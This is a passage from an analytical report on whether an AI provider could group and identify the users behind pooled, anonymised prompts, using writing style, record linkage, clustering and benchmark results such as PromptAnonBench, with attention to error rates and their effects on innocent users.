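The Copilot data have better user labels, based on logins and cookies, and also show that users have strong habits. Over the six months, the complexity of an individual's messages rose by 6% to 10%. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large, mostly because newer users differed from earlier ones, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. However, Hicke and Tomlinson measured broad properties, such as sentence length and type of task, that many users can share. If thousands of people consistently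 wrote 12-word sentences about cooking, the provider could not use these properties to tell them apart.

The way people write prompts also changes over time. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) compared prompts people shared in 2023 and 2025. About 63% of the 2023 prompts named the action the user wanted, compared with 48% in 2025. The others relied on context, as in "below is my essay". Part of the drop came from the 2025 prompts including more follow-up messages, which need less explanation. Prompts also became more fragmentary and less polite, which leaves less text for identifying a user's style. But a user who still writes "please" becomes easier to pick out as others stop.

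People's writing changes enough over the years to matter for identifying authors. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) collected forum posts, reviews and stories spanning 21 years from a German fan fiction site. Their models had to decide whether two texts had the same author, which was true of half the pairs. To make topic less useful as a clue, they drew the two texts in each same-author pair from different discussions or works. When they trained and tested on the same type of text, the best F1 scores were 0.89 for reviews, 0.80 for stories and 0.78 for forum posts.

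In tests on pairs of texts written from under a year to about ten years apart, scores fell by up to 0.21 as the gap grew. A provider usually needs to link conversations only days or weeks apart. In that time, a person's style probably changes much less than their tasks.

A change of genre lowered scores by a similar amount. A model trained on reviews scored 0.89 on reviews, but the score was about 0.2 lower when the training texts were stories or forum posts. A language model trained on a mixture of all three did better, scoring 0.77 when one text in the pair was a review and the other a forum post. This suggests that training on many kinds of request would help a provider recognise someone who uses the same assistant for both code and complaints. But Kiefer and colleagues excluded texts under 50 words, and their forum posts averaged 173, so none of these scores can be applied directly to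 18-word prompts.

### When a model writes or polishes the prompt

Writing style can help separate users only if their own wording reaches the provider. Some people ask one model to improve a prompt before sending it to another, and some applications do this automatically. A trainee nurse's "pls shorten, its for my placement mentor" might arrive as "Please condense the following reflection for review by a clinical placement mentor."

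Malik and Awan measured how rewriting text with a language model affects authorship attribution. They used LUAR to build a profile of each author from original writing, then had a small language model rewrite other texts by the same people for clarity and professionalism. All the originals predate modern text generators.

| Type of text | Authors | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after rewriting |
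|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Workplace email | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The rewritten news articles could still be matched to their authors because each journalist covered a fixed subject. Rewriting had weakened the journalists' styles too, since a method that used only common function words became less accurate on their articles. Topic should also help identify the authors of polished prompts. Polishing would remove the nurse's "pls" and her missing apostrophes but leave the placement.

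Commercial models had much the same effect. Rewriting by GPT-4o-mini lowered accuracy by 58.5 points on blogs and 53.8 on email. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice did not help much, and most of what LUAR had relied on still disappeared. A conventional grammar corrector did far less damage, lowering accuracy by 15 points on blogs, compared with 66.5 for the language model.

Collecting more messages only partly made up for the loss. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify every author, but accuracy on rewritten messages levelled off near 50%. That is still ten times chance, so the rewriting left some identifying information in the messages.

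These tests compare rewritten texts with profiles built from originals. A provider would face the same comparison if a user polished only some of her prompts, and it might mistake her polished and unpolished messages for two people's work. If she polished all of them, her profile would also be built from rewritten text and would include any habits that survive the rewriting. Accuracy might then be higher, but Malik and Awan did not test this. They did find that rewritten texts by different authors became more alike, which would make false merges more likely for a provider that relied on style.

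Kiefer and colleagues looked for a change in the fan fiction site's texts after ChatGPT's release and found no measurable effect on their models' accuracy. This is weak evidence of how often office workers or programmers use a model to polish their prompts, because people who write stories and reviews for pleasure may have little reason to do so. With coding agents, some of the text in the user's turn may come from the program itself, and its style would reveal nothing about the user.

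## Turning links into groups, and how errors grow with the pool

None of these signals can sort a large pool by itself, so a provider would have to combine them. It would score each pair of conversations on every signal and add up the scores, then link the pairs with high totals and use the links to form groups. Statisticians have followed much the same steps since the 1950s to match birth and marriage records that belong to the same people, a task known as record linkage or entity resolution.

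Comparing every pair becomes impractical as the pool grows. A pool of 20,000 conversations has about 200 million pairs, and a pool of a million has about 500 billion. Record linkage therefore usually begins with blocking, which compares only records that share some property, such as a year of birth. A provider might compare only conversations that share a rare word or a folder path.

No later step can link a pair that blocking left out. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one person recorded as both Salomea Skłodowska and Marie Curie. The trainee nurse's complaint to her landlord may likewise share no rare word with her placement reports, in which case a provider that blocked on rare words would never compare them.

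### Adding up the evidence

The standard scoring rule comes from a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, explain that it needs two probabilities for each signal. One, *m*, is the probability that two records agree on the signal if they belong to the same person. The other, *u*, is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. The score for one signal is the same kind of ratio as for template slots, expressed in bits:

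log₂(*m* / *u*) if the records agree

log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*)) if they don't

The pair's total is the sum over all signals. Here are invented figures for the writing assistant Quill.

| Signal | *m* | *u* | Bits if the pair agrees | Bits if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same version of Quill | 80% | 20% | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Same part of the day | 50% | 25% | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| A rare word in common | 50% | 0.2% | +8.0 | −1.0 |
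| Similar writing style | 40% | 5% | +3.0 | −0.7 |

The nurse's Monday and Thursday requests both contain "pls" and "placement". If they agree on all four signals, the pair scores 14 bits. Her Friday complaint shares no rare word with the Monday request, so that pair scores 2 + 1 − 1 + 3 = 5 bits.

Whether 5 bits is enough depends on the size of the pool. If Quill has 1,000 users with 20 conversations each, every conversation has 19 others from the same user and 19,980 from other people. The odds that two random conversations come from the same user are about 1 to 1,050. Five bits multiply those odds by 32, which gives a 3% chance that the nurse wrote both requests. With 10 such users, the starting odds are 1 to 9.5, and the same 5 bits give a 77% chance.

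Fellegi and Sunter's rule links pairs of records that score above an upper threshold, leaves pairs below a lower threshold unlinked, and sends those in between to a person for review. For fixed limits on false links and missed links, this rule sends the fewest pairs to review, according to *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016).

As with Quill's languages and time zones, adding the scores is right only if the signals are independent among both same-user and different-user pairs. The nurse's classmate works the same ward and shifts, so the two share rare words and active hours. If 80% of different-user pairs with a ward word in common also agree on the time of day, agreement on time should subtract 0.7 bits instead of adding 1.

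Binette and Steorts cite a test by Xu and colleagues in which modelling the dependence between fields improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. Most signals in prompts distinguish people poorly, so a provider would probably need to model the dependence.

The rule also wrongly treats each pair as independent of the others. If conversations A and B come from the same user, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. The rule may still accept the first two pairs and reject the third, and the provider then has to resolve the contradiction when it forms groups.

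### Why a good test fails in a large pool

As the pool grows, even a test that finds 80% of true pairs and wrongly accepts only 1% of the others goes from producing mostly correct links to mostly wrong ones.

| | 10 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200 | 20,000 |
| Pairs from the same user | 1,900 | 190,000 |
| Pairs from different users | 18,000 | 199,800,000 |
| Right links (80% of same-user pairs) | 1,520 | 152,000 |
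| Wrong links (1% of different-user pairs) | 180 | 1,998,000 |
| Share of links that are right | 89% | 7% |

The number of users rose a hundredfold, and so did the number of same-user pairs. But the number of different-user pairs rose more than ten-thousandfold. For *N* users with *k* conversations each, a test that finds a share *t* of true pairs and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the rest gives

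share of links that are right = *t* / (*t* + *f* × *k*(*N* − 1)/(*k* − 1)).

If the test links 80% of same-user pairs and 1% of different-user pairs, half of the links are already wrong with 77 users. For 90% of the links to be right with 1,000 users, the test could make only about 16,900 wrong links. It would have to link only about 1 in 12,000 different-user pairs, a rate nearly 120 times lower than 1%.

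Record linkage can be far stricter than this when the records contain names. Binette and Steorts describe a 1959 project by Newcombe and colleagues that matched 34,138 birth records in British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records, using family names, initials, birthplaces and some ages. The project found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong. If each birth had at most one link, there were no more than about 240 wrong links out of nearly four billion possible pairs.

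A provider could raise the threshold of its own test, but it would then miss more true pairs. In the 1,000-user pool, a pair needs 13.2 bits to have a 90% chance of being a true pair. Under the invented figures for Quill, only pairs that agree on all four signals reach that score, and 8% of true pairs do. In a pool of 10 users, 6.4 bits would be enough, and 44% of true pairs would pass.

### Forming groups from links

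The simplest way to form groups, called connected components, is to put two conversations together whenever a chain of links connects them. This method resolves every contradiction by merging, so one wrong link between two users puts all their conversations in one group.

Even in the small pool, all ten users would almost certainly end up in one group, although 89% of the links are right, because the 180 wrong links average four for each of the 45 pairs of users. In the large pool, the stricter test would still leave each user with about 34 wrong links to other people. If wrong links fall at random, one giant group starts to form once the average user has more than one wrong link. To stay below that point, the provider could wrongly accept only about 1 in 400,000 different-user pairs.

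Real errors aren't random. Many would link the same few people, such as students on one course, so grouping might keep working in a somewhat larger pool. But there is also a limit to how far the threshold can rise. Joining a user's 20 conversations takes at least 19 links, and a test that finds 8% of true pairs would supply only about 15 per user, so most users would be split into several groups.

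*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse on a benchmark of five million records. The grouping had an F1 score of 0.667 when each record joined its best match, but only 0.002 with connected components.

The same change raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 on a set of bibliography records by joining fragments of the same entry. Pavani and colleagues conclude that chaining links is safe if more than 90% of the baseline method's pairs are right. But in their own results on a set of place names, chaining lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771 even though 99.4% of the baseline pairs were right.

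Records with little information cause many of the bad links. Pavani and colleagues give the example of a restaurant record that contains only the name "Sakura Sushi". Because it has no address, it matches both the Portland and Seattle branches and joins them. A conversation containing only "make this shorter" could join two users in the same way. One remedy is to require a higher score for pairs with few details to compare. On a set of music records, this raised the purity of the groups from 77.7% to 86.1%.

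Another remedy is to check each merge. Before joining two groups, Pavani and colleagues' system compares up to three typical records from each and cancels the merge if any comparison fails. This raised F1 on the place names to 0.972. On the music records, where only about half of the baseline's pairs were right, F1 still fell from 0.540 to 0.277.

#### Average linkage

Average linkage starts with every conversation in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose conversations are most similar on average. It stops when no two groups are similar enough. A single link, good or bad, now has little effect. If the nurse has five conversations about her placement and five about her landlord, there are 25 pairs between the two sets. If one pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 24 have 0.2, the average is only 0.23, so the method would probably leave her conversations in two groups.

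Pham and colleagues tested a version that first finds connected components and then applies average linkage inside each one. It can split a component that contains several users, but it can't rejoin one user's conversations if they fell into different components.

#### Leiden

The Leiden algorithm searches for groups with many links inside and few between them. It moves one conversation at a time to whichever neighbouring group most improves an overall score, then treats each group as a single point and repeats. A refinement step prevents groups from containing poorly connected parts.

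The usual score is modularity, which compares the links inside each group with the number expected by chance:

*Q* = Σ [*L*_g / *L* − *γ* (*d*_g / 2*L*)²]

Here *L* is the number of links in the pool, *L*_g the number inside group *g*, and *d*_g the number of link ends in the group. The setting *γ* controls how small the groups are.

Modularity can fail to detect small groups in a large pool because the score depends on the whole pool. Suppose two users each have 20 conversations, with 152 correct links among each user's 20, and one wrong link joins the two users. At the standard setting of *γ* = 1, merging them would lower *Q* in a pool of 10 such users, but merging the same pair would raise *Q* in a pool of 1,000.

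Lauren and colleagues note that Leiden's step-by-step procedure seems to reduce this problem. A different score, the constant Potts model, avoids it by keeping only groups that meet a fixed density threshold.

Their study compared eleven grouping algorithms on record-linkage data. On 50,000 synthetic records, Leiden with modularity removed 66% of the avoidable error that connected components made. On 6.9 million South African laboratory records from people with HIV, the Potts version removed 37%. Most of the improvement came from finding matches that a fixed threshold had missed.

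Leiden may help less with pooled prompts than with patient records. If the records contain names and dates of birth, two dense groups joined by one weak link are probably two different patients. In Quill's traffic, they could just as easily be one nurse's prompts about her placement and about her landlord. Leiden can also wrongly treat many weak links as strong evidence. Lauren and colleagues mention first names such as "John", which produce many nearly worthless matches, and a popular prompt template would do the same.

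#### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN looks for regions where conversations lie close together, tries many definitions of "close", and keeps the groups that persist across them. It labels the rest as noise. If someone sends near-identical requests all day, their conversations form a dense region that is easy to find. If someone asks about ten unrelated things, or has fewer conversations than the minimum group size, their conversations may be labeled as noise. If several people use the same template, their conversations may form one dense region and become one group.

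### The unknown number of users

Some grouping methods require the number of groups as an input. Pham and colleagues and Lauren and colleagues both left these methods out because nobody would know that number in practice. With the methods they used, the number of groups depends on the threshold and other settings, so poorly chosen settings will give a poor estimate of the number of users.

Most of the methods need labelled examples to choose good settings. Pham and colleagues tuned theirs on the earliest three-quarters of their conversations, whose users they knew, and grouped the most recent quarter. A provider could tune its settings on traffic from intermediaries that send end-user identifiers. That would work best if those intermediaries' users behave like the users in the unlabelled pool. Developers using a coding agent, for example, would be a poor guide to people writing letters with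 Quill.

Fellegi and Sunter's model also offers a rough estimate without labels. It treats the comparisons as a mixture,

*p*(*γ*) = *λm*(*γ*) + (1 − *λ*)*u*(*γ*),

where *γ* is now the pattern of agreements between two conversations and *λ* is the share of pairs that match. An algorithm can estimate *m*, *u* and *λ* together from the patterns in unlabelled data. If all users are equally active, the number of users is roughly 1/*λ*. In the large Quill pool, this gives about 1,050 instead of 1,000.

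Because matching pairs are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed error rate. If the provider believed that its test wrongly accepted 1% of different-user pairs and the true rate was 1.05%, it would estimate about 630 users. Unequal activity also distorts the estimate. If one user sent half of the conversations and 999 others shared the rest equally, a quarter of all pairs would match, and 1/*λ* would be about four.

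### Scoring a grouping

A researcher who knows the true users can score a grouping by counting the pairs of records it gets right, but this favours large groups. Lauren and colleagues point out that 100 records in one group make 4,950 pairs, while 100 records in 50 groups of two make only 50.

BCubed scores give every conversation equal weight instead. For conversation *i*, let *C*ᵢ be the group the provider put it in and *A*ᵢ the set of all conversations from its true user. Then:

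precision(*i*) = |*C*ᵢ ∩ *A*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|

recall(*i*) = |*C*ᵢ ∩ *A*ᵢ| / |*A*ᵢ|

For each conversation, precision is the share of its group that comes from the same user, and recall is the share of that user's conversations that are in the group. Both include the conversation itself. In this example, the provider has sorted six conversations from three users into two groups.

| Conversation | True user | Provider's group | Precision | Recall |
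|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse | X | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | Nurse | X | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Nurse | Y | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Classmate | Y | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 5 | Classmate | Y | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 6 | Beekeeper | Y | 1/4 | 1/1 |
| Average | | | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The false merge in group Y lowers precision, and the false split of the nurse lowers recall. BCubed F combines the two averages:

F = 2 × 0.58 × 0.78 / (0.58 + 0.78) = 0.67

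A provider that made no links would do equally well here, because putting every conversation in its own group gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/6, and so also an F of 0.67. Putting all six in one group gives 0.56. With 1,000 users and 20 conversations each, making no links would score only about 0.1. An F score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for making no links on the same data. It can also be high when results for occasional users are poor, because busy users contribute more conversations to the average.

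### How identification holds up in larger crowds

The base-rate arithmetic assumes that a test's error rates stay the same as the pool grows. Studies of identification measure the effect of population size directly, but usually in an easier task, where the system has a profile of everyone in the population and has to choose the one that matches a new record.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, developed a way to forecast accuracy in a large population from results in a small one. They begin with exact details such as postcode and age. If four people share the same details, a guess among them is right 25% of the time. Averaged over *n* people, the accuracy is

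*κ* = (1/*n*) Σ 1/|*S*(*x*)|,

where *S*(*x*) is the set of people with the same details as person *x*.

The researchers' model describes how *κ* falls as *n* grows, using two numbers. One measures how much information the details contain on average, and the other measures how heavy the tail of rare combinations is. For example, if a method is right for 99% of people in a population of 100 and 80% in a population of 1,000, the model predicts about 21% for 10,000. If accuracy fell by another 19 points instead, it would be 61%.

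Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 476 accuracy curves. In forecasts for populations ten times larger than the sample, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for matching on exact details and 10 for machine-learning methods, including one that identifies authors by their writing. The accuracy curve for that writing-based method fell quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates. The model suggests that in a country's whole online population, the method might recognise only a few people with unusual styles or topics, but this is a long extrapolation from a test with 500 authors.

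The accuracy of some other methods declines much more slowly as the pool grows. One face-recognition system is forecast to be 62% accurate among all 7.53 billion people on Earth. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) reports measured results for phone apps, where knowing five of a person's apps was enough to identify 45.89% of people in a population of 1 million and 32.09% in one of 3.5 million.

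The prompt test by Patel and colleagues falls between these cases. Its accuracy dropped by about 15 points when the number of users rose tenfold. Repeated prompts may have slowed the decline, since they can be easy to match in a pool of any size. Pham and colleagues found that giving their system more past conversations sometimes made it less successful, because the extra data also added candidate users.

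These results suggest that folder paths would separate users in a large pool more reliably than writing style would, because a style that only one person in 500 has would no longer be distinctive among 50,000.

### What each error does in use

A false merge attributes one person's requests to another. Suppose the provider investigates any group with five or more worrying requests. A chemistry teacher, a crime novelist and three curious students might each send one. If the provider merges their requests into one group, five harmless people will look like a single user with a suspicious pattern.

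A false split has the opposite effect. When someone divides a forbidden task into 12 innocent-looking requests, the pattern is visible only if the provider sees them together. If the provider splits those requests into four groups of three, no group reaches the threshold.

The average error rate also doesn't show whom the errors affect. Rocher and colleagues warn that a system with 99% accuracy may repeatedly misidentify the same group of people. Binette and Steorts describe a comparable problem with Georgia's "exact match" law for voter registration. A typo or a variant spelling of a name could put a registration on hold, and a study they cite showed how the law could mainly affect non-white voters. In pooled traffic, false merges would probably most often affect people who send short, ordinary requests, because little in their text distinguishes them from others.

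Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the provider does with the result. In the pool of 1,000 users, the test that finds 80% of true pairs and wrongly accepts 1% of the others would link a suspicious conversation to about 15 others from the same user and 200 from other people. An analyst looking for the rest of that user's conversations could read those 215 instead of all 20,000. But if the provider cut off everyone with a linked conversation, it would block about 180 innocent users along with the guilty one.

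Tepping, a statistician whose 1968 work Binette and Steorts describe, proposed choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. If acting wrongly costs *a*, failing to act on a real case costs *b*, and correct decisions cost nothing, the provider should act when the probability of a real case is above

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If missing a case is 10 times as bad as wasting a review, the provider should review anything with a probability above 9%. If wrongly blocking a user is 20 times as bad as missing a case, it should block only above 95%. Evidence that puts the probability between these thresholds justifies a review but not a block.

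A case for blocking someone also usually depends on several links. If a pattern consists of five conversations joined by four links, and each link independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five conversations came from one person is only about 81%. To raise that to 95%, each link would need about a 98.7% chance of being right.

The provider can avoid some of these errors by reporting the group to the intermediary before blocking anyone. The intermediary can check its records to see whether the requests came from one account, which would reveal a false merge. It can also find the account's other requests and repair a false split, but only if the provider found at least one part of the pattern suspicious enough to report.

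## How accurate separation has been in tests

Pham and colleagues ran the published test closest to the provider's problem. Their benchmark, PromptAnonBench, imitates a service that strips IP addresses and account details from people's prompts, obscures their timing, and forwards them to a provider. In one part of the test, a program has to sort thousands of conversations by author without user labels. The task follows the 2016 round of PAN, a series of contests in authorship analysis.

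The resulting groups were much better than naive ones but far from correct. The BCubed F score was about 0.45 to 0.6 on conversations with coding agents, depending on the grouping algorithm, and about 0.4 to 0.5 on conversations with a general chatbot. Three naive groupings that ignore the text scored about 0.1 to 0.3: every conversation alone, all conversations together, and randomly shuffled group labels.

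An F score of 0.5 can describe very different groupings. Suppose a user has 20 conversations. If precision and recall are both 0.5, a typical group contains 10 of her conversations and 10 from other people. If precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.35, the score is also 0.5, but a typical group contains seven of her conversations and about one from someone else. The second grouping would be much safer to act on, though it would miss most of her conversations.

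These scores are not comparable with the 64% accuracy that Patel and colleagues reported for prompts from WildChat, because their system had labelled examples from every user and only had to choose the right profile.

### Where the conversations came from

Pham and colleagues kept only the users' side of each conversation, from two collections of real traffic.

| | WildChat | SWE-Chat |
|---|---|---|
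| Type of use | General chatbot | Coding agents |
| Period | 2024–2025 | 2026 |
| Conversations | 172,509 | 3,989 |
| Users | 25,357 | 146 |
| Conversations per user | 7 | 27 |
| Turns per conversation | 4 | 8 |
| Median words per conversation | 45 | 58 |

The texts are short by the standards of authorship research. The median document in a well-known collection of news articles for authorship tests has 510 words.

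Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026, *SWE-chat*) collected the SWE-Chat sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents and publishes it alongside their code. They warn that these developers are early adopters and may not represent other users. The collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026. Pham and colleagues started from about 6,000, so a larger version of their test is already possible.

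The labels for SWE-Chat are fairly reliable. Pham and colleagues used the developer's GitHub username as the label. If no username was available, they used the repository's name, as long as the repository wasn't linked to several people.

WildChat has no accounts, so it defines a user as a combination of hashed IP address, browser language setting and user-agent string. The user-agent string usually includes the browser's version, so one person could count as two users after a software update. Two colleagues who share an office IP address could count as a single user if they have the same browser and language settings.

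Pham and colleagues argue that splitting people in this way can only make their results look worse. That is reasonable when the task is to recognise a returning user, because a correct match counts as an error if the person has come back under a new label. The argument is less convincing for grouping. Suppose the trainee nurse asks about her placement in March and her landlord in May, and a browser update in between gives her a new label. A program that puts the two topics in separate groups is scored as fully correct, although it has split one person in two.

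### Cleaning the data

Repeated prompts can make the test far too easy, so the researchers removed most of them from WildChat. They kept only the first copy of any exact duplicate. If several users had sent conversations with the same first or last 50 characters, the researchers removed all of those conversations, because a manual check suggested that most came from automated programs. If one user had sent them all, they kept the earliest two.

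The test on SWE-Chat excluded file paths, web addresses, GitHub usernames and repository names, as well as system prompts and the tool definitions that coding agents add automatically. The program therefore worked without some of the most distinctive text a provider would receive, such as a folder path containing the developer's name.

The researchers set aside the most recent quarter of each collection for testing, including about 43,000 WildChat conversations. The grouping program used the earlier conversations only to tune its settings.

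The program compared conversations using Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which converted at most the first 8,192 tokens of each into a list of 3,072 numbers. The Leiden algorithm gave the best grouping on SWE-Chat. On WildChat, connected components did slightly better than the other algorithms, even though it merges two users whenever a single wrong link joins them.

One possible reason is that a strict threshold avoids most wrong links. Connected components would then join only very similar conversations, such as repeated attempts at one task, so many groups would contain one person's work on one subject rather than everything that person sent. A provider could use such groups to follow a single project, but someone who spread a forbidden task across subjects that seem unrelated would still appear as several users.

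### Matching conversations to known users

The naming test, the second part of PromptAnonBench, assumes that some people used the provider's service under their own accounts before switching to an anonymous one. For each anonymous conversation, the program has to decide whether the author is one of these known users and, if so, which one.

Pham and colleagues report two rates for this task:

detection and identification rate = known users with at least one conversation matched to the right account ÷ all known users in the test

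false acceptance rate = unknown users with at least one conversation matched to any account ÷ all unknown users in the test

Both rates depend on the threshold for a match. These are the results at a false acceptance rate of 10%, when the known conversations came from the period just before the test.

| Dataset | Known users in the test | Known users found | Found by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
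| SWE-Chat | About 30 | 50–75% | At most 5% |
| WildChat | About 500–1,500 | Up to about 10% | At most 1% |

The SWE-Chat result represents only about 15 to 23 people. With 30 users, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the range in the table is a rough guide.

The best method depended on how much text each user had supplied. Comparing a new conversation with the average of each known user's earlier ones worked well on SWE-Chat, where users had more conversations. On WildChat, this method did worse than finding the single most similar earlier conversation, and worse than training a classifier to tell the known users apart.

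On SWE-Chat, embeddings from a large commercial model were clearly better than character n-grams, which are counts of four-character sequences. On WildChat, which contains ordinary chats, n-grams combined with the trained classifier did as well as embeddings or slightly better at low false acceptance rates.

### Why one correct match is a generous test

A known user counts as found if the program matches just one of her conversations correctly. This makes active users look easy to identify. If the program recognises each conversation with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of finding a user with *k* conversations is

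1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

Suppose the program recognises only 5% of each known user's conversations.

| Conversations in the test | Chance that the user counts as found |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 20 | 64% |

The user with 20 conversations has a 64% chance of counting as found, but on average the program recognises only one of her 20. One correct match may be enough to expose her if that conversation is sensitive, but a provider trying to see everything she did would still miss the other 19.

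The same rule makes the test stricter about false acceptances. An unknown user with 20 conversations counts as a false acceptance if any one of them matches a known account. To keep that chance at 10%, the program could wrongly accept only about 0.5% of such a user's conversations.

Mistaking one known user for another does not count against the program in either rate. If it assigns one of the nurse's conversations to her account and six others to her classmate's, she still counts as found. Pham and colleagues also tested letting the program name several candidates for each conversation. On WildChat, the program then found noticeably more users, because its first guess was often wrong even for conversations that had passed the threshold. On SWE-Chat, the change made almost no difference, since most first guesses that passed were already right.

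A false acceptance rate of 10% can also produce many errors when most people in the pool are unknown users. At the WildChat rates, in a pool of 1,000 known users and 5,000 unknown ones, the program would correctly identify about 100 known users and link about 500 unknown users to someone else's account.

### Longer conversations and older records

Matching with embeddings tended to improve as conversations got longer. More text gives the program more subjects and phrases to compare. Matching with character n-grams showed no consistent pattern as length increased.

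To measure the effect of elapsed time, Pham and colleagues divided the earlier conversations into three equal parts by date and tried each as the set of known conversations. The program found fewer users when the set was older, though it still did much better than chance. The researchers suggest two causes. People's topics and writing may have changed, and the mix of known and unknown users also differed between periods. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the decline came from changes in individual people.

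In one example from WildChat, however, the program correctly linked two conversations held five months apart, choosing from more than 40,000 candidates.

Rewriting the text before it reached the provider helped little. In preliminary tests, having language models re-examine the best candidates cost more without improving the results.

### What the benchmark leaves out

A provider with ordinary pooled traffic would have more evidence than the program in PromptAnonBench, because it would also see arrival times, system prompts, tool definitions and folder paths. It could therefore group requests more accurately than the program did on SWE-Chat.

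Other features of the benchmark make the task easier than it would be in practice. The program receives whole conversations, whereas a provider would first have to work out which requests belong together, and mistakes at that stage would carry over into the groups. If an intermediary sends each task as a single request, the provider would also have far less text to compare than in a conversation with four or eight turns.

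The users in the benchmark also have more varied habits than the users of one application. One person on WildChat may ask for poems and another about tax, so the program can separate them by subject, whereas everyone who uses the railway's ticket assistant asks about trains. The researchers removed repeated prompts and automated conversations, and with them much of the traffic in which different people send nearly the same text. This made the test a fairer measure of how recognisable individual writers are, but less like the pooled traffic of an application that fills in a fixed form.

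SWE-Chat has a similar weakness. Baumann and colleagues collected its sessions from many separate public projects, more than 700 in the current release. Conversations can still reveal a project's subject after its name is removed, so the program may often have separated developers by recognising what they were building. If 146 developers at one company worked on the same code, their conversations would be much more alike, and the test doesn't show how well the program would separate those developers.

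### Earlier tests on pooled web searches

Researchers studied a similar problem with search engines years before LLM chatbots appeared. *Vanity fair* (Jones, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) examined the privacy of search logs that bundle several users' queries together. *On the effectiveness of Anonymizing Networks for Web Search Privacy* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2011) measured how well a search engine could pick out one person's queries from those arriving through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The search engine receives the text of every query but not the sender's identity, much as an AI provider does with pooled prompts.

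The researchers used three months of searches that AOL had released in 2006, with a number in place of each user's name. They treated the first two months as the search engine's earlier records of its users and the third as the anonymous traffic. They chose 60 people to look for and mixed each one's queries with those of 99 to 999 others. They trained a classifier for each person on the words and length of that person's earlier queries.

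On average, the classifier found about 26% of a person's queries in a pool of 100 users and 19% in a pool of 1,000. The drop was small for a tenfold increase in pool size, probably because rare words remained distinctive. Results varied widely between people, and for a few users the classifier found 80% to 98% of the queries even in the largest pool. It tended to do better with people who searched often, typed long queries or searched for sensitive subjects, since fewer people in the AOL data did these things.

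A low detection rate can still be useful, as one user's results show. This person sent 192 of the 46,254 queries in a pool of 100 users. The classifier attributed 61 queries to this user, 45 of them correctly. It found less than a quarter of the user's queries, but 74% of those it selected were correct, compared with 0.4% for a random selection. Elsewhere in the paper, Peddinti and Saxena report a detection rate above 58% for the same user, so these counts illustrate the method better than they measure its accuracy.

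Another query shows how attribution gets harder as the pool grows. A search for "j c penney catalog" resembled the user's earlier searches, and the classifier attributed it correctly among 100 users. Among 300 users, other people had used the same words so often that the classifier no longer attributed it correctly.

Peddinti and Saxena tested matching Tor searches to known users, so their results don't measure separation. They assume that the search engine has a list of everyone who might be using Tor and two months of searches from each. A provider with an unlabelled pool has no such records unless its users also have their own accounts.

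### People who share a streaming account

A household that shares one film account is a very small pool, since two or more people may be rating films through that account. In *Identifying Users From Their Rating Patterns*, Bento, Fawaz and colleagues (2011) tried to work out which household member had given each rating. They had data from 290 households, 272 of them with two members, and already knew who had given most of the earlier ratings.

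Their error rates depended heavily on the type of evidence they used.

| Evidence | Ratings attributed to the wrong person |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 51% |
| Taste in films, allowing for changes over the year | 37% |
| Day of the week alone | 12% |
| Taste, timing and other context combined | 4% |

Members of the same household tended to rate films on different days, with hardly any overlap in many households, so timing was a much better guide than taste to who had rated a film. However, most tests used ratings hidden at random. If someone rated 20 films one Tuesday evening, some of those ratings could be hidden while the others were still labelled, which would make the day of the week look more reliable than it would be for a new visit.

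This result suggests that the timing data PromptAnonBench omits would be useful, but mainly in small pools. Even if every user were active on only one day of the week, the day would provide at most log₂(7), or 2.8 bits, of information. That is enough to tell two people apart if they use different days, but in a pool of 1,000 it would leave about 140 candidates. Peddinti and Saxena's classifier did not become more accurate when they added the approximate time of day of each search in a pool of 100 users.

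Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012) attempted a harder version, much closer to separation, in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*. They had no labelled ratings from the people sharing an account and ignored timing, so their program had to divide the account's films between two people using only the ratings.

They described each film *j* with a list of numbers, **v**ⱼ, calculated from the ratings of all the service's users. They then assumed that a person's rating of the film was approximately

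*r*ⱼ = **u** · **v**ⱼ + *z*,

where **u** is a list of numbers for that person's tastes and *z* reflects how generous the person's ratings are overall. If two people share an account, one set of tastes will fit some of the ratings and a different set will fit the others.

In one version of the method, the program randomly assigns the films to two imaginary people and finds the tastes that best fit each person's ratings. It then reassigns each film to the person whose tastes better predict its rating, and repeats the fitting and reassignment. A program could in principle divide a pool of prompts the same way, improving its profile of each user as it reassigns conversations.

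The researchers tested the program on the 272 real two-person households and on 300 artificial accounts, each made by combining the ratings of two Netflix users. Because it doesn't matter which person the program calls "first", even the worst division assigns at least half of the films to the right person. They also split single users' ratings at random and ran the program on those to find out what chance alone would produce.

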